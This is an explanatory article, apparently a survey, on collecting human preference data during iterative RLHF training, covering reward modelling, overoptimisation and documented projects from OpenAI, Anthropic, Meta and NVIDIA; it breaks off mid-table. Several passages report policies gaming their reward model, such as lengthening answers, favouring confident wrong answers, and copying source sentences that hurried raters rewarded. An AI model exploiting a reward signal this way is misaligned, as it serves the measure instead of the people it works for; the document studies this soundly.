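# Collecting live human feedback during iterative model training

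## How human preferences train a model, round by round

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. Developers apply it mostly to language models, the systems behind chatbots, once those models can already write fluent text. People read two or more answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their picks, and the developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the second model. Many developers repeat this cycle several times, asking people to judge the updated model's answers. These people are paid, follow instructions and work for hours at a stretch, and their choices take time to reach the developers. Each of these conditions can affect their choices, and therefore what the finished model tends to produce.

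Developers can train a model without human judgement when a program can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code that can be tested. Nobody can write such a check for which of two poems is better. Nathan Lambert explains in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on the method, that preferences are meant for cases like this. People can also recognise a better answer long before they could write one. Asking them to choose between answers is more practical than asking them to mark each one. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful for training.

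### One prompt through one round

The policy is the model in training, which produces answers to prompts. A rater is a person paid to judge those answers, and a comparison is one judgement of which answer to a prompt is better. The reward model is a second model that learns from comparisons to score any answer. A round is one full cycle of collecting comparisons, training the reward model, and training the policy.

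For example, the policy might receive the prompt "Explain to a child why the sky is blue". It samples each token of its answer from a probability distribution, so it can produce two different answers to the same prompt. Answer A describes sunlight scattering off the air in plain words. Answer B is just as accurate but uses the word "wavelength" without explaining it. A rater reads both and picks A. The prompt, both answers and the choice go into the data set, but the rater's reason usually does not.

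Some projects collect more comparisons per prompt by having people rank several answers at once. For the InstructGPT models, introduced in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine answers per prompt. A ranking of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36.

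The reward model is usually a language model too, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. To train it, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. Suppose that 80% of raters would choose answer A. Then exp(−(r(A) − r(B))) must equal 1/0.8 − 1, which is 0.25, so the gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. An even split corresponds to a gap of zero, and a 95% preference for A corresponds to a gap of about 2.94. Only the gap affects the prediction, so scores of 1.39 and 0 give the same prediction as scores of 101.39 and 100.

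Each rater reports only A or B, not a probability such as 80%, and training adjusts the scores to make the reported choices more probable under the formula. If the reward model starts by scoring both answers equally, a choice of A pushes A's score up and B's down. A later choice of B pushes them back, and the push is larger if the gap has widened. If raters choose A four times in five, the pushes balance when A's score is 1.39 higher than B's. In practice, a pair is rarely rated that many times (Ziegler and colleagues sent only 5% of their queries to more than one rater), so the reward model has to pool what it learns across similar prompts and answers.

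Raters take no part in the next stage. The policy answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores every answer, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. If plain explanations for children keep scoring well, the policy produces more of them. This stage uses far more answers than people ever see. Ziegler and colleagues trained their policies on two million generated answers, compared with 60,000 human choices in their summarisation work, so any quirk in those choices can affect the policy many times.

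### The penalty, and what happens when training goes too far

Developers rarely let the policy chase the score freely. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the model it started as:

training reward = r(answer) − β × log(probability now / probability at the start)

If the policy has become 20 times as likely to give a certain answer as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 3. With β set to 0.1, that answer loses 0.3 points. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of distance between two probability distributions, and researchers generally call the whole term the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues used it for several purposes, including keeping the policy within the range of answers where the reward model's scores are still meaningful.

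The strength of the penalty on divergence varies widely. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic set β, the penalty's coefficient, to 0.001. Divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points, and they thought it might be wholly unnecessary.

The penalty guards against overoptimisation, which means training the policy so hard against the reward model that its score keeps rising while real quality falls. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Answer length is the usual example. Suppose that the longer answer in each comparison was nearly always the better one. The reward model learns that longer is better, which is a decent rule for answers of the lengths that raters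 saw. The policy then writes answers much longer than those, and the score keeps rising even though the rule no longer holds.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human choices would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimised policies against the smaller models. Quality, as scored by the large model, rose at first, peaked and then declined as the policy moved further from its start. More comparisons and bigger reward models reduced the decline. In their runs, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training early and did not improve quality at a given distance, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

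How far a policy can safely be optimized depends only weakly on the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a rule under which the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so it is only about 40% larger at 300,000 comparisons than at 600. Their experiments, which again used a model in place of the raters, fitted the rule closely. However, all their comparisons came from the answers of one fixed policy, and most developers don't work that way if they have the resources to do otherwise.

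### Why one round is seldom enough

A reward model learns from an earlier policy's answers but then has to score answers from a policy that training has changed. The more training improves the policy, the more its answers differ from those the reward model learned from. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model's predictions became less reliable at high scores. They attributed this to a shortage of data, because the early policy had produced few excellent answers and raters had seldom compared two of them. Collecting comparisons of the improved policy's answers supplies the missing data.

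The new comparisons are harder, though, because there is less to distinguish two good answers. Bai and colleagues' final reward model correctly predicted raters' choices on 74% of pairs from their earliest models and 67% of pairs from models that had already gone through RLHF.

Gao and colleagues calculated how much additional rounds should help if their measured curves held in every round. For a fixed total distance travelled, the gain grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from four to eight. Under the same assumptions, extra rounds don't reduce the part of the loss that comes from noise in the reward model's scores.

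Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the loop for four rounds with small models and simulated raters. Overoptimisation shrank each round, but most of the improvement had come by the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The best results came from training each new reward model on the comparisons from every round so far and restarting the policy from its original state. Policies that continued from an overoptimised version had trouble recovering. With human raters, pooling comparisons also means that a fourth-round reward model still learns from first-round choices, made by whoever was working at the time and by whatever standard they then held. An experiment with simulated raters can't test for this side effect.

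### Offline, batched and online collection

Developers can combine collection and training in three ways. In offline collection, they gather all the comparisons before training begins. In batched collection, they gather comparisons in blocks between training runs. In online collection, they gather comparisons while the policy is training and update both models as the comparisons arrive. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with simulated raters, compares the three methods. The timelines below use its settings and assume a total of 200,000 comparisons.

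| Mode | Timeline |
|---|---|
| Offline | 200,000 comparisons of the starting policy's answers → train the reward model → train the policy → finished |
| Batched | 25,600 comparisons of the starting policy's answers → train both models → 25,600 comparisons of the new policy's answers → train both again on everything so far → and so on, about eight times |
| Online | 64 comparisons → small adjustment to both models → 64 comparisons of the adjusted policy's answers → small adjustment → and so on, about 3,100 times |

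The modes differ in staleness, the gap between the policy whose answers the raters judged and the policy now in training. With offline collection, the gap grows as long as training continues. Batched collection resets it with every block, and online collection keeps it close to zero. Asghari and colleagues note that shorter blocks improve the result but require more training runs, because each block requires training both models anew.

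Unlike simulated raters, which reply immediately, people take time to respond, so an online system has to keep them supplied with work and wait for their answers, as OpenAI's system did in 2019.

The meaning of "online" varies in this literature. The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses only two categories and counts any scheme that gathers further comparisons during training as online. Bai and colleagues called their system "iterated online", though it was batched by the definitions above. They noted that their usage was unconventional because they trained a new model at each step, roughly once a week.

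### The assumption underneath

As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, this process assumes that for any prompt and any two answers, there is one fixed probability that the first is preferred, and that every label is a noisy reading of it. Disagreement between raters is therefore not a problem in itself. Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and a reward model can learn well from such labels as long as the choices vary around a fixed probability.

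There are reasons to doubt that it does, even apart from working conditions. The reward model gives each answer a single number, so it can't represent a rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert points out that people's preferences over complicated things are sometimes circular in this way. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no settled view, or made up a view on the spot. "Helpful" may mean informative to one rater and comforting to another. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. That figure doesn't carry over directly to comparisons, because the raters were scoring on a 100-point scale instead of choosing between answers, and removing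 raters at random would also flip some close verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the assumption is reasonable where one answer is clearly better than the other, but later rounds tend to contain fewer such pairs.

The way a laboratory collects feedback can shift the training target further. Time pressure encourages snap judgements, and length or a confident tone is quicker to spot than a factual error. Fatigue may have a similar effect even on raters with plenty of time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that the effects of such states average out if the states come and go at random, but not if they persist and tilt choices the same way. If rested raters would choose A 80% of the time and tired ones 60%, a model trained on equal amounts of data from both learns a 70% preference for A, however large the data set. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but have not measured the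 effect, and most of the public evidence on strain among such workers comes from content moderation, where people screen material for harm.

Raters' standards can also change. A rater who has spent weeks with a better model may reject an answer that would have won in the first round. When some of their models were rated closer together than in an earlier test, Bai and colleagues gave changed expectations as one possible reason, though they gave more weight to a change in how the models generated text. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, treats drift in raters' labels over time as a common source of error and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits.

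The pool of raters also changes as people leave and join. Bai and colleagues did not keep their pool fixed. If the newcomers have different tastes, the average preference shifts even if no one changes their mind. Much of the work goes through vendors, companies that recruit, manage and pay raters on a laboratory's behalf. The vendor's rules on pay, speed and acceptable work affect what raters focus on, and so do the instructions for each task. Rewriting an instruction can reverse a choice for the same rater and the same answers. The laboratory and vendor agree on these instructions, and according to Lambert, outsiders do not normally see them.

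## How documented projects collected feedback during training

Most public knowledge of how laboratories collect comparisons comes from a handful of reports they published between 2019 and 2024. The earliest project described in them tried fully online collection and abandoned it. Later projects collected comparisons in batches, often weekly, and by 2024 some developers were using other models for most of the judging.

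### OpenAI's schedule for online collection

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI built a system that kept training a version of GPT-2 while people judged its answers. The raters worked through the vendor Scale AI. OpenAI's software sent Scale a prompt with four answers, and Scale returned the number of the answer a rater had picked.

Each run trained the policy on 2 million answers. At every point in the run, a formula set how many comparisons OpenAI should already have:

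l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n/T)²)

Here n is the number of answers so far, and T is the planned total of 2 million. N₀ is the number of comparisons available before policy training begins, and N is the number at the end. If N₀ equals N, the formula describes offline collection.

At the halfway point, n/T is 0.5, so the squared term is 0.25 and the last bracket is 0.75. This means three quarters of the comparisons planned for the training period are due by then. The table applies the formula to a run with 60,000 comparisons, the number in OpenAI's largest summarisation runs. The example assumes, for illustration, that 10,000 of them came before policy training started.

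| Policy training completed | Comparisons due | Policy answers per new comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 20 |
| 25% | 31,875 | 27 |
| 50% | 47,500 | 40 |
| 75% | 56,875 | 80 |
| 100% | 60,000 | none due |

Under this schedule, requests for comparisons are most frequent at the start of training, plausibly because early comparisons can influence more of the training that follows. The drawback is that raters see relatively few answers from the last quarter of training, when the policy usually differs most from the initial model.

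Two rules coordinated rating with policy training. If OpenAI had fewer comparisons than l(n), policy training paused until more arrived, which wasted computing time when raters were slow but kept the policy from getting far ahead of them. Whenever the total number of requests sent to Scale fell below l(n) + 1,000, the software sent another batch, so that raters always had at least 1,000 requests waiting. Based on the numbers in the table, this queue meant that at the start of the run, the policy could produce about 20,000 answers, or 1% of the run, before a shortage of comparisons could halt training.

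The team trained the reward model before policy training began, then retrained it 19 times. They spaced the retrainings evenly by number of comparisons, not by time, so about three quarters of them fell in the first half of the run. Each retraining started from the original language model with a fresh final layer and made one pass through all the comparisons collected so far.

Some requests also served as a progress check. Each contained two answers from the starting model and two from the current policy, and the raters' choices showed how often they preferred the current policy's answers. Those choices also became training data.

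### The case for batches

Collecting new comparisons during training seemed to help with summarisation, but not with two simpler tasks about writing style. Ziegler and colleagues still decided against fully online collection.

One difficulty was the complexity of the software. Feedback collection, reward-model training and policy training all ran together, so a bug in any of them broke the whole run. Debugging the machine learning was also slow, because it was hard to work on one part while the others kept changing. The team often had to switch to offline mode to find a fault, then switch back.

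Their remaining reason was quality control. Scale tested its raters on questions that trusted raters had already agreed on, but it had to rework its checks to return answers quickly. Even then, quality was hard to maintain over a long run, and the team often noticed a decline only after training had finished. By the time Scale identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have learned from some of that person's choices. Ziegler and colleagues believed that data quality was the main limit on their results and that online collection had lowered that quality.

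They proposed batched collection as a middle ground, with the reward model fixed while the policy trained. Raters could take much longer to return a batch, leaving time to check their work before any model learned from it. Engineers could also rerun one stage without touching the others. Because the reward model would learn from a fixed batch, developers could use established methods to choose the answers most worth sending to raters.

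The team based this judgement on experience, as it had not yet run the batched version. It cited an earlier study of dialogue systems in which batched and online training performed about equally well in simulation. The team could not tell from its own experiments how much a slower pace would improve the comparisons, because Scale had worked under the same fast-turnaround requirement when collecting data for the offline runs.

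### Anthropic's weekly loop

Bai and colleagues followed a similar plan. In a chat window, a rater typed a request, read two replies and picked the better one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Because the raters wrote the prompts as well as judging the replies, the topics in the data also depended on who was working.

Raters marked how strongly they preferred the reply they had picked. Anthropic discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

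In a separate red-teaming task, raters tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the *more* harmful of the two. This helped Anthropic explore the model's weaknesses, but the data was poor for training because it showed the policy what to avoid and seldom what a thoughtful refusal looked like. Bai and colleagues therefore advised other developers to have raters pick the better reply.

The comparisons came in three tranches:

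| Tranche | Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The starting model, with a reward model picking the best of several candidates (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Policies trained with RLHF and updated about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

The weekly loop ran for about five weeks. In each cycle, Anthropic put its best policy so far into the chat window, mixed the new comparisons with all the older ones, and trained new reward models and then new policies. The loop made the project well known, but it supplied only 22,000 of roughly 162,000 comparisons (about 14%). It supplied none of the red-teaming data, so nearly everything the final reward model learned about harm came from judgements of the starting model's replies.

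RLHF tends to make a policy's answers more alike, and Bai and colleagues worried that this would narrow the data they collected. They partly addressed this by deploying several snapshots at once, taken from different points in a training run and from different cycles of the loop. Raters therefore often compared two versions of the model, which also let Anthropic see which version people preferred. The drawback was that some of each week's data was stale, because it came from policies Anthropic had already replaced.

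### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta also collected comparisons weekly. Its 2023 report on the Llama 2 chat models lists 14 batches with 1,418,091 comparisons in all, nearly nine times Anthropic's total. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last, because Meta kept adding raters and the raters worked faster as they became familiar with the task. The first seven batches made up only a fifth of the total, so the final reward models were trained mainly on answers from later chat models.

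To keep the feedback current, Meta gathered comparisons of the latest model's answers before training each new version. Raters wrote a prompt and chose between two answers from different variants of the model. They also said whether their choice was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test its reward models.

Meta asked for fairly simple prompts at first and more complex ones as the project went on. Later batches also differed from earlier ones in their models and raters. Raters reported more near-ties in later batches, which Meta attributed to the improving models, but the published figures cannot separate that cause from the changes in prompts and raters.

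Meta used the 14 batches to develop five successive versions of the policy, named RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. For the first four, it used only rejection sampling, in which the model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the model trained on those. Up to V3, Meta took these answers only from the immediately preceding version. V3 was worse than earlier versions at some tasks, such as writing rhyming lines in poems, so a model trained only on the newest outputs can evidently lose skills it learned in earlier rounds. Meta then started including the best answers from all earlier versions and reported that this solved the problem.

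*Llama 2* also reports that Meta first paid people to write example answers for the model to imitate. Meta stopped after collecting 27,540, having found that the model's own answers were often as good, and decided to put more of its effort into having people compare answers.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with new comparisons. After each round, Meta deployed several models and showed raters two answers, each from a different model. Some models were specialists, such as one trained mostly on code, which Meta used to collect comparisons on programming. Raters could also improve the answer they had picked by editing it or telling the model what to change. This gave some prompts three ranked answers, with the edited one at the top.

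Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons, old and new, and used it to pick the best of 10 to 30 candidate answers for the policy to imitate. Meta also trained the policy directly on comparisons using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. For DPO, Meta used mainly the newest batches, because their answers were closest to what the current policy would write. A judgement from the first round therefore had little direct effect on the policy by the sixth, but it could still affect which answers the reward model picked.

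Meta kept only the pairs in which the rater had called one answer "better" or "significantly better". The results in *Llama 2* suggest why, since the earlier helpfulness reward model had predicted raters' choices on 81% of the pairs with the clearest preferences but only 55% of those with negligible ones, barely better than chance. Discarding close pairs removes a lot of random error, but it also removes the pairs that would teach a reward model to tell one good answer from another. Later rounds produce these pairs most often.

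About 82% of the Llama 3 comparisons concerned general English, and the rest concerned coding, reasoning and tool use, and languages other than English. The Llama 3 report does not give the total number of comparisons. In his newsletter Interconnects in 2024, Lambert used the Llama 2 figures and rumours to estimate Meta's likely spending on comparisons at $10–20 million or more.

He also suggested that the rounds are mostly a practical matter, because vendors deliver comparisons in instalments and developers like to see early whether the project is working. This fits the contracts described in Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, under which vendors deliver weekly batches over, for example, six weeks. If he is right, the number of rounds in a published report mostly reflects a delivery schedule and is weak evidence of how often a policy needs fresh comparisons.

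### Nemotron: many rounds with few human judgements

The chip company NVIDIA also trained its Nemotron-4 model in rounds, but most of them involved no people. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), the whole process used only about 20,000 human-annotated examples. Half were demonstrations for the model to imitate. NVIDIA used the other half, a data set called HelpSteer2, to train the reward model and to tune the policy on preferences. Models generated over 98% of the data for tuning on demonstrations and preferences. NVIDIA said it relied on generated data because collecting high-quality human data is slow and expensive.

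NVIDIA built synthetic comparisons by having several intermediate versions of its model answer the same prompt and then selecting the better answer. Where a prompt had a known correct answer or a program could check the result, NVIDIA preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one. For the remaining prompts, it initially had a language model compare two answers twice, with the order reversed the second time, and kept the pair only if the model picked the same answer both times.

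In later iterations the reward model replaced the language model as the judge. On the hardest chat questions in RewardBench, a standard test of such judges, the reward model picked the right answer 87% of the time and the language model 54%. The reward model was trained on the HelpSteer2 examples, so most comparisons without a checkable answer now depended on a small, fixed set of human judgements.

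NVIDIA trained an early version of Nemotron on data generated by an outside model, Mixtral. That version outperformed Mixtral and generated the next dataset. According to Interconnects, the project went through two rounds of imitation training and four of preference training.

Nemotron used new answers in every iteration but not new human judgements for its reward model, whereas the Anthropic and Meta loops collected both. Raters therefore never had the chance to correct the reward model on answers from the later, stronger policies. Its high accuracy on RewardBench is only partly reassuring, because a fixed test does not show how well a reward model scores answers from a policy trained against it. Lambert noted at the time that few people considered Nemotron as well tuned as Llama 3.1, but the two projects differed in too many ways for this to show the effect of human comparisons alone.

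### What laboratories disclose now

Disclosure has declined since these reports. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined the public documents on six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama, and Alibaba's Qwen. He graded each family's documents from 0 to 4 on each of ten questions, such as who the raters were and how many comparisons the developer had collected. Only GPT, Claude and Llama earned high grades, all for early reports from 2022 and 2023.

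The later documents that Chalkidis quotes give little detail about feedback collection. OpenAI stated that it had collected additional comparisons to train GPT-4's reward models, but gave no number. In its August 2025 document on GPT-5, it did not state whether or how it used human judgements. Anthropic confirmed in its documents on Claude 3 and Claude 4 that it works with companies whose workers select preferred outputs, again without giving figures. In the model card for Llama 4, Meta mentioned a combination of human data from vendors and synthetic data. Google reported that human raters compared answers for Gemini, but not how many raters or comparisons there were.

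Chalkidis gives three explanations for the lack of reporting more weight than the obvious one, commercial secrecy. Developers now write mostly about reasoning, tool use and other new abilities. They may have changed too little in how they collect human feedback to think it worth reporting. Or they may have replaced much of it with AI feedback. It is unclear from the documents which of these matters most. The lack of reporting alone is poor evidence that developers have stopped using human feedback, and Anthropic's statement shows that people were still comparing outputs for Claude in May 2025. Chalkidis also objects that leaving out this information hides the work of the people who supply the data.

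Lambert describes a similar situation in 2026, with professional workforces still generating data sets for the most popular language models, but the exact balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models unknown. Chat applications also collect comparisons from ordinary users by sometimes showing two answers and asking which is better. Depending on the application, the company may train on these choices or only use them to evaluate its models.

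### AI judges, automatic checks and rubrics

Three substitutes have taken over work that human raters used to do. The simplest is another language model that judges the answers. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a preference data set made without human raters. Developers sampled four answers to each prompt from a pool of models, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The pool included the model in training, so some of the answers reflected its current behavior, as they would with live human feedback. Anthropic's Constitutional AI also uses feedback from an AI, guided by a written list of principles.

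AI judges are especially attractive for work that people find tedious. Meta considered human annotation largely impractical for examples with very long documents, because they take so long to read, so it relied mainly on synthetic data for them. An AI judge also returns verdicts almost immediately and does not tire. But it can have its own biases, so NVIDIA asked for every verdict twice.

For mathematics and programming, developers can often use automatic checks instead of a judge. This approach, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has become common, but it covers only part of what people used to judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that even with such a check, developers still have to decide what else to reward, such as style or length, and by how much.

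Rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria for a good answer, extend automatic scoring to open-ended tasks. A rubric for the earlier request to explain to a child why the sky is blue might require that the physics is right, that a child would know every word, and that the answer is short enough. A language model checks the answer against each criterion, and the results combine into a single score. This score is easier to inspect than a reward model's, but as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* notes, it depends heavily on the quality of the checking model.

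According to *C2* (2026), most methods take their rubrics from human annotators or commercial models and largely assume that the rubrics are correct. *C2* instead derives rubrics from ordinary pairwise preferences and trains the checking model to reject any that look unreliable. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) similarly uses existing preference data. One model writes a rubric, another scores each answer against it separately, and both earn a reward when the scores put the answers in the same order as the recorded preference.

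*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used human preferences to train a model to write rubrics for long research reports. The rubrics it wrote for each request matched people's choices better than one general rubric that people had written for all requests. Training worked best with a reward that combined human preferences with other signals, but human preferences alone did almost as well.

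In methods like these, people no longer compare the current policy's answers, but their recorded choices still define what counts as a good rubric. The rubric then scores answers from policies those people never saw. Any shared bias in the recorded choices can pass into the rubrics. The problems of collecting feedback in a live loop therefore still matter, but they now affect the policy indirectly, and developers have fewer chances to notice them.

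None of this research shows how much of a leading model's training still depends on human comparisons. Chalkidis found no figures on how many comparisons developers had collected, or from how many people, for the 2025 models in his survey. According to Lambert, no developer of an open model had released all its human preference data along with its collection methods as of 2026. The largest recent releases come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project, the source of Nemotron's 10,000 examples.

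## What fast turnaround gains and what delay costs

Turnaround is the time between when the policy writes an answer and when training uses a person's verdict on it. Anthropic and Meta worked in roughly weekly cycles, while one coding product now completes a cycle in two hours or less. A shorter turnaround keeps the comparisons close to what the policy currently writes, but it leaves less time to check them. There is some evidence that a shorter turnaround produces a better model, but less than one might expect.

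### Where the time goes

| Stage | What a delay there holds up |
|---|---|
| Sampling: the policy writes the answers | Raters in a live chat, who can't continue until the replies appear |
| Routing: software passes the answers to raters | The answers themselves, which age in the queue if the policy is still training |
| Reading: a rater reads and chooses | That comparison; hiring more raters increases the total but doesn't bring any one verdict back sooner |
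| Checking: the vendor or laboratory looks for bad work | The release of comparisons to the reward model |
| Return: the vendor delivers the comparisons | Retraining; in a weekly delivery, Monday's choices wait for Friday's |
| Retraining: the laboratory updates the reward model | The policy, which has to wait or train against the old reward model |

Slow sampling can cost raters money when they are paid by the task. At a hypothetical $3 per conversation, a rater earns $18 an hour if each conversation takes ten minutes, but $15 if slow replies make it take twelve. Raters told Bai and colleagues at Anthropic that the rejection-sampling models, which wrote several candidate replies for every one shown, were slower to talk to, and the researchers raised their pay in response. About 80% of the data came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs that generally pays by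 the task. Without the raise, raters would have had a reason to make up the time by reading less carefully.

A queue like the one OpenAI used in 2019 keeps raters from having to wait, but the policy continues training while the answers are in the queue. A chat can't use a queue this way because the rater's next message depends on the reply they just picked.

Reading time is harder to cut. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early study in which people compared video clips of an agent's behaviour, reports that raters needed a while to understand what was happening in a short clip. For longer clips, the time grew roughly in proportion to length. If text works the same way, shortening answers that are already short saves little time. Ziegler and colleagues showed raters four answers to each prompt at once, so raters read the prompt only once for all four.

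The effect of a delay depends more on whether the policy keeps training during it than on how long it lasts. In batched collection, the policy doesn't change while raters work, so a slow batch adds no staleness but reduces the number of rounds that fit into a project. Ten weeks is enough for five two-week rounds or ten one-week rounds, and by Gao and colleagues' logarithmic estimate, going from five rounds to ten helps as much as going from one to two. In online collection, a delay means either leaving expensive computers idle or training further on old judgements.

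### What a stale reward model gets wrong

A stale reward model has to score answers unlike those it learned from. Bai and colleagues give an example in which the question was how US presidential elections work. One answer admitted ignorance and suggested a Google search. The other gave a long, confident explanation that put the number of electors at 270, when there are 538. Their reward model scored the confident answer much higher. This may be because Anthropic's researchers wrote both answers, while the reward model had learned only from answers written by models. Training can also lead a policy to produce answers unlike those the reward model learned from, and the policy will then come to favour whichever of them the reward model overrates.

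The 2017 study found a clear case of this in the video game Pong. When the reward model learned only from clips gathered at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which made rallies very long. The reward model had captured only part of what people wanted, presumably because the early clips showed many lost points and few good attempts to win one.

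Bai and colleagues tried to find when a reward model stops being reliable. They split their comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, and trained a policy against only one of them. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the one used for training gave the policy higher scores than the other did. This may understate the problem, because both halves came from the same older models and the two reward models could make the same mistakes. Raters' preferences between successive versions of the policy also differed from the reward model's predictions, and Bai and colleagues attributed a significant part of that gap to the change in the policy's answers.

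Unfamiliar answers don't always ruin training, though. Bai and colleagues also trained policies more than fifty times smaller than the models that wrote nearly all the judged answers. The small policies were harder to keep stable, but they still improved.

### Tests with human judgements

Few projects have compared fresh human judgements with old ones, and none has fully isolated the effect of freshness. Ziegler and colleagues trained two summarisers on 60,000 comparisons each, one set collected online and the other offline. Three raters then voted on pairs of summaries for 1,024 articles. The online summariser won 64% to 36% on Reddit posts and 65% to 35% on news stories. The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit posts, without explaining the difference.

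With 1,024 articles, the sampling error on a figure like 64% is about 1.5 percentage points, so the choice of articles can't account for the result, but luck in the training runs might. Repeating runs with human raters was expensive, and the team had no estimate of how much results varied between runs. Its other results suggest they varied a lot. On Reddit posts, a summariser trained on 60,000 comparisons beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, and the extra data is unlikely to have done that much harm. The team also scored summaries with ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference summary. The online model led by almost nothing on Reddit and by about three points on news, a gap that Ziegler and colleagues warned could be largely noise.

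On the writing-style tasks, with 5,000 comparisons each, raters split evenly between the online and offline models on cheerful text and preferred the online model 52% to 48% on vivid description. Ziegler and colleagues suggest the difference may have been small because the style tasks needed so little data. Results with 5,000 and 20,000 comparisons were similar, so comparisons of fresher answers would probably not have improved the models much.

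Another problem is that Scale's raters supplied both the training data and the final verdicts, an arrangement Ziegler and colleagues themselves called perilous. Their online summariser copied whole sentences from the source 98% of the time on news. Copying keeps a summary accurate and is quick to spot, so hurried raters may have checked for it instead of judging quality. The team said it missed this problem partly because online collection made quality control harder. The online model's win therefore shows that these raters preferred its summaries, but they may have done so partly because copying was easy to spot.

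Anthropic's online models had beaten its earlier ones, but they had also been trained on about 20% more comparisons and with better settings. To control for these differences, Bai and colleagues trained two new helpfulness policies with identical settings and the same total number of comparisons. One used about 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's replies. The other used about 15,000 from each of the project's three data sources: the starting model, rejection sampling and the weekly online loop. Raters clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

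However, the two data sets also differed in who judged the responses. Anthropic's pool of raters changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues thought the raters had probably improved over time. The first tranche came from the early pool and the online tranche from the late one. If the later raters were more careful, a reward model trained on their choices would have been better even if they had judged the starting model's responses instead. The raters also wrote the prompts, and each policy trained partly on the prompts from its own data set, so a change in the pool could have affected the result that way too.

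A third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, which selects among the starting model's replies without changing the model. The experiment therefore also can't separate the value of an up-to-date policy from the value of seeing better answers, however obtained. A cleaner design would have the same raters judge answers from old and new policies during the same weeks, then train a reward model on each set.

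DeepMind tested two rounds of feedback and training in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022). The agents followed spoken-style instructions in a simulated 3D playroom, and raters watched recordings and marked the moments when an agent moved towards its goal or away from it. In the two-round test, people asked the agent to build towers. The first round used 55,000 recorded episodes of an agent trained only to imitate humans. DeepMind trained a reward model and a new agent on these, then collected another 66,000 episodes with the new agent and repeated the process.

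Each round produced a better agent, and the second-round agent scored higher than human players at building towers. But DeepMind added the new episodes to the old ones, so the second reward model had more than twice as much data as the first, and some of the improvement could have come from the extra data alone. Abramson and colleagues argue more generally that fresh feedback should matter because people can judge only the behaviour they see, so a reward model is useful only near the policy that produced that behaviour.

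### Repeated rounds with a simulated judge

Simulation allows a closer look at freshness, because the judge never changes. Wolf and colleagues used a judge with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a policy with 410 million and reward models with 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the judge compared the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts. They varied three parts of the process:

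| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Comparisons for the reward model | The newest round only; all rounds pooled; a sample from all rounds, kept to the size of one round |
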